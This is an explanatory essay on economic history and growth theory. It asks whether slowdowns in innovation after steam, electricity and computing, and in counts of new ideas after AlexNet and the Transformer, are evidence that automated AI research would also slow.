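# Historical slowdowns after general-purpose technologies as evidence about automated AI research

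## General-purpose technologies, research productivity and the argument from past slowdowns

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Economic historians study them because they seem to drive much of long-run technical progress. Some of the historical and publication data suggest a common pattern in which innovation around a new general-purpose technology rises quickly and then slows.

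Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that those companies aim to automate the rest of AI research too. If AI systems improve AI systems, progress might speed up sharply, or it might slow, as it did after steam and electricity. How far the history supports the second outcome depends on what slowed in the past and whether the reasons apply to research done by machines.

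### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology in 1995. As the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, the technology must spread to most sectors, improve over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and lead to further innovation in the sectors that apply it. The last criterion does the most to distinguish a general-purpose technology from an invention that is merely popular.

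*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb raised output per hour almost everywhere. Once every workplace had bulbs, productivity stayed higher, but its growth went back to trend. The dynamo let factory owners replace the belts that had carried power from a central engine, and without the belts they could rearrange the whole floor. Each rearrangement raised productivity further.

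Inventions in the adopting sectors also raise demand for the core technology. That demand funds improvements to the technology, which open up more uses. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, point out that this loop can be weak for reasons unrelated to the ideas themselves. An inventor in one sector captures little of the benefit the invention brings to other sectors, and so invests too little.

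An invention of a method of invention is a new way of doing research that raises the output of research itself, not only of production. The phrase goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which described hybrid corn in the United States as "an invention of a method of inventing". Breeders self-pollinated plants for four or more years to get pure inbred lines, which were weak, and then crossed unrelated lines. Some of the offspring were markedly better than the original varieties. Producing such seed commercially was impractical until 1918, when Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station suggested crossing two crosses. *Hybrid Corn* used this description because no single hybrid suited the whole country. Growing seasons, insects and diseases differ, so breeders had to repeat the procedure for each area.

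A technology can change how research is done without being general-purpose, and vice versa. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse that changed how biomedical researchers work but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Digital computing did change research and was also general-purpose. They argued that the same is probably true of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, because classification and prediction are limiting steps in many kinds of research. They did not think it was true of robotics or of older AI built on symbols and rules. They also conceded that the dynamics of technologies that are both are "as yet poorly understood". This makes it hard to reason from precedent, since there are very few such technologies to compare with.

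Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) apply the criteria to generative AI in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. As evidence of spread, they cite a Gallup finding that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% used it daily. As evidence of improvement, they note that better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. Their examples of further inventions are coding agents and industrial robots that run on AI models. They call the evidence that generative AI belongs in both categories "suggestive", whereas the longer 2025 version of their paper called it "substantial".

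AI research is one of the fields that adopt AI, so this method of invention can be used to improve itself. Computer chips have long had a similar feedback loop, since better chips run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think what may be new with AI is the share of the work that the current generation could do in producing the next.

### Four things "slowdown" can mean

New ideas may arrive less often. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count a noun as a new idea when it first appears in at least ten computer-science papers two years in a row. The yearly share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, then fell each time. This measure weights every idea equally, so it can fall even while a few important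 ideas speed up progress.

The technology may improve more slowly. For example, an engine's efficiency might rise 1% a year after previously rising 5% a year. This sense of slowdown matters most for forecasts about AI, and slowdowns in the other three senses are at best indirect evidence for it.

Adoption may reach saturation. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that Iowa's farmers planted hybrid seed on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and 90% in 1940, and that by 1959 the share was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt. Adoption leveled off because there was hardly any land left to convert, which doesn't show whether breeders had run out of improvements. Griliches noted that better hybrids would raise the ceiling on adoption in places where it was lower.

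Finally, each researcher may achieve less. The usual measure is research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort devoted to it. It can fall for decades even if the technology keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose 100 researchers improve a device by 10% a year. Seven years later it takes 200 researchers to get the same 10%, and seven years after that it takes 400. Research productivity has then fallen by three quarters, from 0.1% per researcher to 0.025%, although the device has kept improving by 10% a year.

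Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that exponential growth has generally come from large increases in research effort that offset falling research productivity. For example, they calculate that each doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet the doublings continued. Falling productivity per researcher therefore suggests that growth would slow if research effort stopped increasing.

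### The growth equation

To see when they can stop without harm, it helps to have the standard equation, which descends from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and the record of the industrial countries did not bear this out. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

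where A is the level of the technology and E is research effort, meaning the effective amount of research labour at work, human or automated. For AI, A stands for software quality: how much capability or output a given stock of computing hardware yields. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) captures what economists call stepping on toes: researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort can produce.

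Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is exact if effort has grown at a steady rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r this way, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but they can differ otherwise. For instance, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's quantity is 1.5.

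The equation's predictions depend heavily on where the research effort comes from. The table shows the yearly growth rate of A, starting at 10% in each row, as A doubles and then doubles again.

| Research effort | λ and β | A = 1 | A = 2 | A = 4 | A = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 and 1 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Doubles every seven years | 1 and 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Proportional to A | 1 and 2 (r = 0.5) | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
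| Proportional to A | 1 and 1 (r = 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Proportional to A | 1 and 0.5 (r = 2) | 10% | 14% | 20% | 28% |

With a fixed number of researchers, A gains the same absolute amount every year, so its doublings take 10 years, then 20, then 40. Progress never stops, but the growth rate falls towards zero, and a smaller β only slows the fall. As Ord notes, if ideas get harder to find at all, a constant workforce cannot sustain even exponential growth.

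When effort grows at a constant rate, the technology settles into steady growth at λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β, a result that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies to the whole economy. If the technology grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than the growing effort can offset, so growth slows; if it grows more slowly, the reverse happens. With λ = 1, β = 2 and effort growing 4% a year, the technology grows 2% a year. If the growth of effort falls to 2%, the technology's growth gradually falls to 1%, although β has not changed. Someone who saw only the technology's growth rate could not tell this from a world in which effort kept growing at 4% and β had doubled.

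If AI automates research, E might become proportional to A. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If better software means AI systems need less compute to run, the same hardware can run proportionally more of them as researchers. If better software makes them more capable, each one contributes more, and the paper assumes that this gain is also proportional, a step it calls "potentially questionable". The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), so it rises as A grows only if r is above 1.

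When r is below 1, feedback makes the slowdown milder but does not reverse it. In the row with r = 0.5, growth halves at each doubling, whereas with a fixed workforce and the same β of 2 it would fall to a quarter. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour or computing hardware. With Chan and colleagues' illustrative values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

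This idealised case assumes that AI systems do all the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short. While humans still do most of the work, research effort is closer to a fixed human part plus an automated part that grows with A. If the automated part is 1% of the total, doubling it raises total effort by only 1%. The feedback could therefore exist but be barely visible for some time.

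What should count as labour is also disputed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats gains in efficiency as growth in the number of automated researchers, while gains in capability add no researchers. Capability gains instead raise a ceiling on what research can achieve, which research approaches only as efficiency improves. If that is right, an AI industry that produced increasingly capable systems without increasing their number would be in the same position as one with a fixed research workforce.

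### The argument from past slowdowns

The case for expecting automated AI research to slow can now be put in steps:

1. Innovation around past general-purpose technologies, and after past research breakthroughs, rose quickly and then slowed.
2. Identifiable causes produced those slowdowns: easy ideas ran out, research inputs did not grow fast enough, and the way researchers train and choose topics narrowed the search.
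3. Those causes apply to AI research that AI systems carry out.
4. So automated AI research will slow too.

An argument that past technologies slowed should use "slowed" in one sense throughout. A drop in new nouns per year after the Transformer and a drop in productivity growth after electrification are different events, so they don't form a trend. The sample is also small. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of only sixteen general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants, and there are no counts of the inventions that followed early ones such as the waterwheel. Even the recent cases are disputed. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that computing did not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the two eras were similar.

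Listing plausible causes of a slowdown doesn't establish which one was responsible, because several can have the same effect on the data. Growth halves, for example, if either research effort grows half as fast or β doubles. Lu and colleagues add that standard growth theory attributes difficulty to the stock of ideas and represents researchers only by their number. They argue that a field can also exhaust itself by converging on a winning approach, which uses up the variety that the next breakthrough would have drawn on. The equation has no separate term for this convergence, so it would probably appear as a low λ or as ideas that seem to be getting harder to find. An economist who took the estimate at face value would mistake an effect of the researchers' behavior for an inherent difficulty in finding ideas.

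Most of the dispute is over whether the causes of past slowdowns would also slow automated research. Even if ideas keep getting harder to find as they always have, progress will accelerate if research effort grows fast enough in response. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this reply, and central estimates of r for AI software tend to lie above 1, with wide uncertainty. A defender of the argument from past slowdowns therefore has to show that r is below 1 for automated research, or that something else stops effort from growing with A.

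The analogy between past slowdowns and automated AI research looks weakest on slow-growing inputs. In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth, because people do the research and populations take decades to multiply. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the US researcher population took seven decades to grow as much. But an AI research workforce also needs computing power for its experiments, and training runs take months. Limits like these could slow automated research even if none of the historical causes applied. The prediction of a slowdown would then be correct, but for reasons that had little to do with the history.

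The conclusion that progress will eventually slow is nearly certain if no date is attached. Chan and colleagues, who think a large acceleration is possible, accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Ord adds that growth that ends in a plateau can first be explosive, for a short time but over a very large range of capability. The historical pattern is a quick rise followed by a slowdown, and an intelligence explosion that ran out after a thousandfold improvement would fit it. To count against such an explosion, the argument needs an estimate of how much progress comes before the slowdown, and past cases help only if they provide evidence about that amount.

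## What happened to innovation after steam, electricity and computing

Economic historians work mostly from productivity because no one kept count of the inventions that followed the steam engine. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, and total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists calculate total factor productivity growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output, so it reflects new technology along with better management, shifts between industries and measurement error. It also lags behind invention, because a new machine doesn't raise output until someone installs it.

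For all three technologies, productivity growth stayed low for years or decades after the key invention, then rose, and later fell back. An early burst does sometimes appear in narrower data, such as the output of a single industry or the cost of steam power.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated steam's contribution to British labour productivity by adding the effects of workers having more steam power and of steam power getting cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the owners of steam engines received 2.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, which multiply to about 0.09 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Over the same period, the real cost of one horsepower for a year fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved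 1.84% of national output, or another 0.05 points a year.

The table's second column gives the yearly percentage fall in the real cost of steam power. The remaining columns give steam's contribution to labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Fall in cost of steam power | Stationary engines | Railways | Steam in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 2.8 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
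| 1800–30 | about 0 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The cost of steam power fell quickly at first, thanks to Watt, but there were so few engines that this barely affected the economy as a whole. Costs fell only a quarter faster in 1850–70 than in 1760–1800, but the later fall added twelve times as much to growth. Even in 1830, steam had only just matched water as a source of power, and engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock.

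Crafts estimates that the improvement then stopped, with a gain of zero for 1800–30 and a possible range from −0.6% to 1.2% a year. Watt's engines ran at low pressure, and high-pressure engines used far less coal. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, were already using high-pressure engines in tin mines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills could not use them profitably until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. After 1850 the theory of heat explained why high pressure worked so well, and engineers put much more effort into it.

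The coal needed for the same work fell by about 60% at each of three steps in the steam engine's development, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. A Newcomen engine, the type that preceded Watt's, burned 30 pounds of coal to do what a Watt engine did with 12.5. A high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5 pounds, and one from the early twentieth century needed 2. Costs fell fastest after 1830, although someone who judged steam in that year by the previous thirty could reasonably have thought that the easy improvements had run out. That may even have been true of low-pressure engines.

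Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam's contribution to growth peaked in 1850–70, about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The estimates leave out spillovers, meaning productivity gains in other industries that engine makers were not paid for. Counting them would probably push the gains later still. For instance, the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster together.

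The drop after 1870, from 0.38 to 0.21 points, came entirely from railways. Stationary engines contributed slightly more than before. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year in 1830–50, when Britain was building its main lines, but by only 0.4% a year after 1870. The end of that building boom accounts for more than half of the drop in the railways' contribution, and slower gains in railway efficiency account for the rest. Most of the slowdown therefore came from slower adoption, because Britain already had most of the railways it needed.

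Steam contributed more to industrial productivity growth during the wider slowdown in late Victorian Britain than before it. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911, while the contribution from the spread of steam engines rose from 0.11 percentage points a year in 1830–70 to 0.20 in 1870–1910. Crafts therefore rejects historians' well-known explanation that industry slowed because steam's potential for further productivity gains had run out. The argument from past slowdowns needs a link between the technology and the slowdown that followed it. That link fails in this case, which economists had treated as a good example.

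### Electricity

In 1900, about twenty years after the first practical light bulb, 3% of US homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from economist Paul David's 1990 comparison of the dynamo and the computer, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* discusses.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a pause of about three decades in US manufacturing, when total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year. Annual growth was more than 5% between 1919 and 1929 and about 2% from 1929 to 1937.

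At first, factory owners often just added electric motors to the machinery they already had. One motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines. In the 1920s, many owners gave each machine its own motor instead. They could then do without heavy shafts and belts, build lighter single-storey factories, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

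The surge was unusually broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, and in the other, transport equipment, it had already been exceptionally fast the decade before. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause, and electrification is an obvious candidate. But they think electrification was only part of the explanation, and that changes in the labor market were the other part. More than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States before 1914. The war and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended that, and real hourly wages in industry rose to 50–70% above their level of a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer, which suited electrified plants because a mistake in one place could disrupt the whole flow of production.

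How big the surge looks depends on the measure. In David and Wright's series, total factor productivity growth rises more than sevenfold, from 0.7% a year in 1889–1909 to 5.3% in 1919–29. *Attributes of the Post-War Decade*, from a National Bureau of Economic Research book, reports that output per factory worker rose 30% between 1899 and 1914 and about 43% between 1919 and 1929. That works out at a doubling of annual growth, from 1.8% to 3.6%.

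In manufacturing, then, the fast growth lasted about ten years. Whether the whole economy slowed after 1929 is disputed. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, calculates that total factor productivity outside farming grew by 2.31% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.02% in the 1920s. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, reports that manufacturing's share of the growth fell from 83% in 1919–29 to 48% during the Depression. Advances in transport, public utilities and distribution more than made up for manufacturing's smaller contribution.

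Estimates of productivity growth in the 1930s depend heavily on the end year. John Kendrick, whose 1961 data Field uses, compared 1929 with 1937 and found that productivity in the private economy grew by 1.6% a year, less than in the 1920s. But 14.3% of the labour force was unemployed in 1937, and productivity usually looks worse in a slump. Field instead ends in 1941, when unemployment was 9.9% and little of the war production had begun. From 1929 to 1941, the same data show growth of 2.27% a year, faster than in the 1920s.

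Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, object that Kendrick's data miss most of the improvement in workers' education. Counting better-educated workers as more labour leaves less growth to attribute to technology. That leaves 1.86% a year for 1929–41, below their figures of 1.98% for 1948–60 and 2.21% for 1960–73. Field later corrected for the unemployment that remained in 1941, which raised his estimate to 2.78%. Bakker and colleagues think no correction is needed, since wages and prices were rising fast by 1941 and the economy had little slack. Field maintains his case for the 1930s in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026). Both sides agree that economy-wide productivity grew at least as fast in the 1930s as in the 1920s, so no general slowdown followed factory electrification's best decade.

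The general slowdown came around 1970. Robert Gordon's estimates, quoted by Bakker and colleagues, show total factor productivity growing 0.46% a year in 1890–1920, 1.89% in 1920–70 and 0.64% in 1970–2014. He attributes this long wave to four clusters of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and entertainment and communications. On this view, growth fell because the economy had already realized most of the gains from those inventions.

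Bakker and colleagues estimated that the great inventions accounted for just under 40% of total factor productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. The three sectors that contributed most to growth were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Allowing for spillovers could raise the great inventions' share to 55% in the 1930s, though there is no agreed way to measure spillovers. The study stops in 1941, so it can't show what happened around 1970. But if the share stayed near half, the fading of the great inventions would explain only part of the fall in productivity growth.

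### Computing

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth had been weak since the early 1970s, even though businesses were buying many computers.

David and Wright thought it was too early to expect large productivity gains from computing. Office and computing machinery provided no more than 1.5% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% by 1990. They judged that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through factories at the start of the twentieth century.

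Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox, because the gains from computers were fast and large compared with those from steam, as economists had expected them to be. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimate that computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth in 1974–90. Steam never added more than 0.38 points a year in Britain. Crafts attributes roughly 0.2 points of the gap to US statisticians adjusting computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Computing's contribution is still larger without that adjustment.

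The surge began in about 1995. US labour productivity grew by 1.54% a year in 1991–95 and by 2.43% a year in 1996–2001. Between those periods, the contribution from information technology doubled from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points. This increase was larger than the whole acceleration in productivity growth.

Computers seem to have helped the firms that bought them. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, compares manufacturing industries that invested heavily in computers with those that did not. Before 1973, labour productivity grew slightly more slowly in the heavy investors, at 2.8% a year against 3.1% in the others. In 1990–96, it grew by 5.7% a year in the heavy investors and 2.6% in the others.

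Labour productivity also rises when firms simply buy more equipment, though, and total factor productivity, which excludes that effect, improved less. In Oliner and Sichel's estimates, its growth rose from 1.02% to 1.24% a year between the early and late 1990s. The part that came from making computers and other information technology rose from 0.41 to 0.77 percentage points, while the part from everything else fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Field likewise describes the advance after 1995 as narrowly concentrated in computers, software and telecommunications. Much of the improvement in the late 1990s was in the production of the new technology itself, and other businesses benefited largely by buying it. In the 1920s, by contrast, electrified factories in nearly every industry were getting more out of their labour and capital.

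The surge faded after about 2004. Baily and colleagues describe the years in which machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones matured as an era of modest productivity growth. Chips kept improving, so the core technology had not stalled. It is less clear why the rest of the economy gained so little from it, and productivity data cannot show whether inventors in other industries had run out of new uses for computers or businesses had finished adopting the uses they already knew about.

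### The output of single industries and lists of inventions

The best historical evidence for a quick rise and then a slowdown comes from single industries. Burns (1934), in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, followed up earlier work by Simon Kuznets and others with 104 continuous series on US production, each covering 45 to 60 years after about 1870. He averaged growth over decades to smooth out business cycles, then fitted each series with a curve that could show growth either speeding up or slowing down. The S-shaped curves that were popular for this purpose always flatten out, so they would show a slowdown in any series.

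Growth slowed in 92 of the 104 series. In a wider set of 142, which included patchier data, 122 slowed by more than 0.2 percentage points per decade, the rate at which US population growth was slowing. The most common result was a fall in annual growth of about one percentage point per decade. Trend growth in pig iron, a typical case, fell from 8.5% a year in 1875 to 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895.

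Some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. If an industry makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 10% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it would become the entire economy in 70 years. Fast-growing young industries therefore have to slow down eventually, even if their engineers never run out of ideas.

Burns's series also count physical output, such as tons of iron, so they would register a better furnace only if it led to more iron. The US economy as a whole was growing rapidly because new industries kept taking over from old ones. In *Cycles in the Growth of Industries* (1934), another chapter of the same book, Burns calls the slowing of individual industries an expression of the economy's "progressiveness". He adds that growth rates in every industry rose and fell around the falling trend. A decade or two of slower growth was therefore weak evidence that an industry had passed its best.

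Historians have also tried to count important inventions directly by compiling dated lists of them. Field cites three. Alfred Kleinknecht's list covers fundamental innovations from 1850 to 1969 and peaks in the 1930s, most clearly for new products. Jacob Schmookler's and Gerhard Mensch's lists peak in the same decade. Each list depends on its compiler's opinion of what was fundamental and gives every invention, including nylon, equal weight. Still, the three compilers worked separately and all found a peak about fifty years after the first power stations. To the extent that these inventions belong to the age of electricity, engines and industrial chemistry, as many do, that age's burst of invention came late.

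Research effort was rising at the same time. US companies founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year in 1919–28 and 73 a year in 1929–36. Manufacturers employed 10,918 research staff in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. The growth equation predicts more inventions when E rises, so the wave of inventions could equally be due to the additional researchers or to ideas becoming easier to find. The lists can't be used to distinguish these explanations without a figure for inventions per researcher.

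### Why the productivity gains came late

A general-purpose technology has little use until people have invented and built the things that go with it. Mills needed stronger boilers before they could use high-pressure steam, and electric motors were most useful in factories with a suitable layout. Economists call these complementary investments.

David and Wright review several models in which growth is delayed after a general-purpose technology arrives, including one by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg. Firms move people and money out of ordinary production to work out how to use the technology. Measured output can suffer for a while because the knowledge they build up doesn't count as output. Old machines and skills lose value, and some industries wait until the technology is cheaper or less risky. Growth picks up once enough complements to the technology exist.

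This account conflates slow invention with slow adoption, where the technology exists but isn't yet worth installing. The two have different implications for automated AI research. The stall in steam between 1800 and 1830 looks mostly like slow invention, because a reliable and affordable high-pressure engine for textile mills did not exist. American factory electrification looks more like slow adoption. Owners had no reason to scrap serviceable plants built for steam or water power, and many waited until the cheap power of the late 1910s and the investment boom of the 1920s.

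Britain offers a partial test, since it could copy what Americans had already learned. It set up a central electricity board in 1926 and built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American. David and Wright conclude that a later adopter can skip many of the pioneer's mistakes. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American peak. They attribute some of the difference to schools and hiring, because American employers, unlike British ones, could draw on a large supply of high-school graduates.

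The delay between a new technology and its effect on productivity has become shorter each time. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computing it was perhaps 25, counting from the microprocessor in the early 1970s. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, calls the lag substantial only for steam and electricity. According to *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a University of Sussex summary of that study, lags occur because technologies improve in small steps, equipment takes time to get cheaper, and firms take time to reorganise. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks AI may also affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, if computing is a guide.

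The long delays are probably the part of this history least relevant to automated AI research. They arose because steam and electricity had to spread through thousands of other people's mines, mills and factories. An AI company that uses its own models to do its research is a single adopter with a strong reason to move quickly. It still needs complements, such as chips and data centres, but the record of factory electrification doesn't show how long those would delay it.

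### Three overlapping cases

The three cases aren't independent. Railways were an application of steam, and electrification spread alongside the car, the assembly line and new chemical processes. David and Wright worry that economists list so many general-purpose technologies that history may not be long enough for them all. If some of these technologies were parts of one larger change, there were fewer separate slowdowns than there appear to be.

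Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of electrification. The surge of the 1920s followed a world war and the end of mass immigration. The 1930s brought the Depression but also extensive road building. Streets and highways were worth 6.5% as much as private fixed capital in 1929 and 10.7% as much in 1941, and Field thinks the new roads raised productivity in trucking, retailing and housing. The Second World War then interrupted civilian research and investment. We can't observe the 1920s with both electric motors and continued mass immigration, so we can't measure how much of the surge would still have happened.

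Crafts is explicit that growth accounting measures how much of the recorded growth came through steam or computers, and that it cannot show how much slower growth would have been without them. Without steam, British investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps canals and better waterwheels, and some of the growth would have happened anyway.

The results also depend on which dates are chosen. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead of Watt's patent adds more than fifty years to steam's delay. Whether the 1930s were better or worse than the decade before depends on whether they are counted as ending in 1937 or 1941. A forecaster will therefore find several possible figures for the number of years between each invention and the slowdown after it.

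Two technologies can spread at similar rates but be followed by periods of high growth that differ greatly in length. David and Wright found that electric motors spread through American factories in 1899–1914 at almost exactly the rate at which computers later spread through American business. They warned readers not to forecast from this match, since such matches are usually coincidences. They were writing in 1999, during the computing surge, which faded about five years later. By their account, the high growth that began with the electrified factory had lasted into the 1970s.

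## Counts of new ideas and disruptive papers after research breakthroughs

Productivity figures mix invention with adoption, so they can't show whether ideas arrived faster or slower after steam or computing. Publication records are a better measure, because researchers publish ideas whether or not any business uses them. Researchers have used these records to count new terms in a field's papers and to check whether later researchers cite a paper in place of the work it built on.

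### How Lu and colleagues count ideas

Lu and colleagues took 7,180,635 English-language computer-science papers, published between 1990 and 2025, from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Software then picked out every noun in the titles and abstracts. Each different noun counts as one idea, and its status in a given year depends on four rules:

- An idea is stable if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the year after.
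- It is new in the first year that it is stable.
- It is dead once it has gone three years in a row without being stable, although it can come back.
- It is active if it has ever been stable and is not currently dead.

Suppose a noun appears in 4 papers in 2012, 15 in 2013, 40 in 2014, 12 in 2015 and 3 a year after that. It is new in 2013 and still stable in 2014. It is no longer stable in 2015, because too few papers use it in 2016, and it counts as dead in 2017.

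The rules produce two yearly figures. The new-idea rate is the number of new ideas divided by the number of stable ones, and the second figure is the number of active ideas. Lu and colleagues fit the active ideas with an S-shaped curve from ecology, where it describes a population growing towards the most that its environment can support:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, n₀ + K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the year growth starts to slow. After year t_d, they multiply the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), which makes it fall away from the S-shape at rate r_d. They fit the six parameters separately for the years before 2012, for 2012–2017 and for the years after 2017. The breaks mark the arrival of AlexNet and the Transformer.

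### The cycles after AlexNet and the Transformer

After AlexNet and the Transformer, the new-idea rate rose and fell differently in AI than in the rest of computer science. The two rates were similar at first, but AI's lead grew with each breakthrough, while the rate in other fields dropped below its pre-2012 level. More ideas also died after the breakthroughs, sometimes with a delay, though the three-year rule would cause some delay by itself.

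The number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling each time and then fell short of it. Lu and colleagues describe the shortfall as modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. They also see the number starting to bend downwards since 2022, in the years of large language models, before reaching its new ceiling, though they concede that these years are too few for a definitive claim. They conclude that each cycle saturates earlier and exhausts its ideas more sharply than the last.

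### Convergence on AI

Lu and colleagues blame the exhaustion on researchers crowding into the winning approach. To measure this crowding, they found the ten most distinctive words in every abstract for each year, those common in that abstract but rare in others. They counted how many papers shared each word and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts, which is 0 when all the words are equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate.

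The coefficient was flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. In a field with only two keywords, this would mean that one went from being about three times as common as the other to about five times as common. Citations also became more unequal. Their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly.

They also labelled 3.7 million authors by the area in which they published most each year: AI, systems or theory. Authors changed label 918,862 times, and 53.8% of the changes ended in AI. The other 46.2% include every move out of AI, so moves into AI outnumbered moves out by at least about 70,000. But AI had a net gain in every year of the data, including years long before AlexNet. The AI label also covers spam detection, handwriting recognition and QR codes, and some authors who changed label may have changed their work very little.

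The chance of moving into AI was highest for fairly successful researchers, at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication rank, with an academic age of 31.8 years. Lu and colleagues call these researchers mid-career, although their first publication was about 32 years earlier.

Peer review also seems to have worsened. In 73,089 reviews of conference papers from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences can no longer find enough reviewers who know the subject. But the reviews from before 2021 appear to come from a single conference, and most of the other venues enter the data in 2023 or 2024, so the change of venues may explain some of the fall.

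Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about ten times as many papers as the others. Accepted papers clustered more around the tastes of those five as reviewing was tied more closely to submissions. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers penalize a mismatch with their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as lower quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not a forecast.

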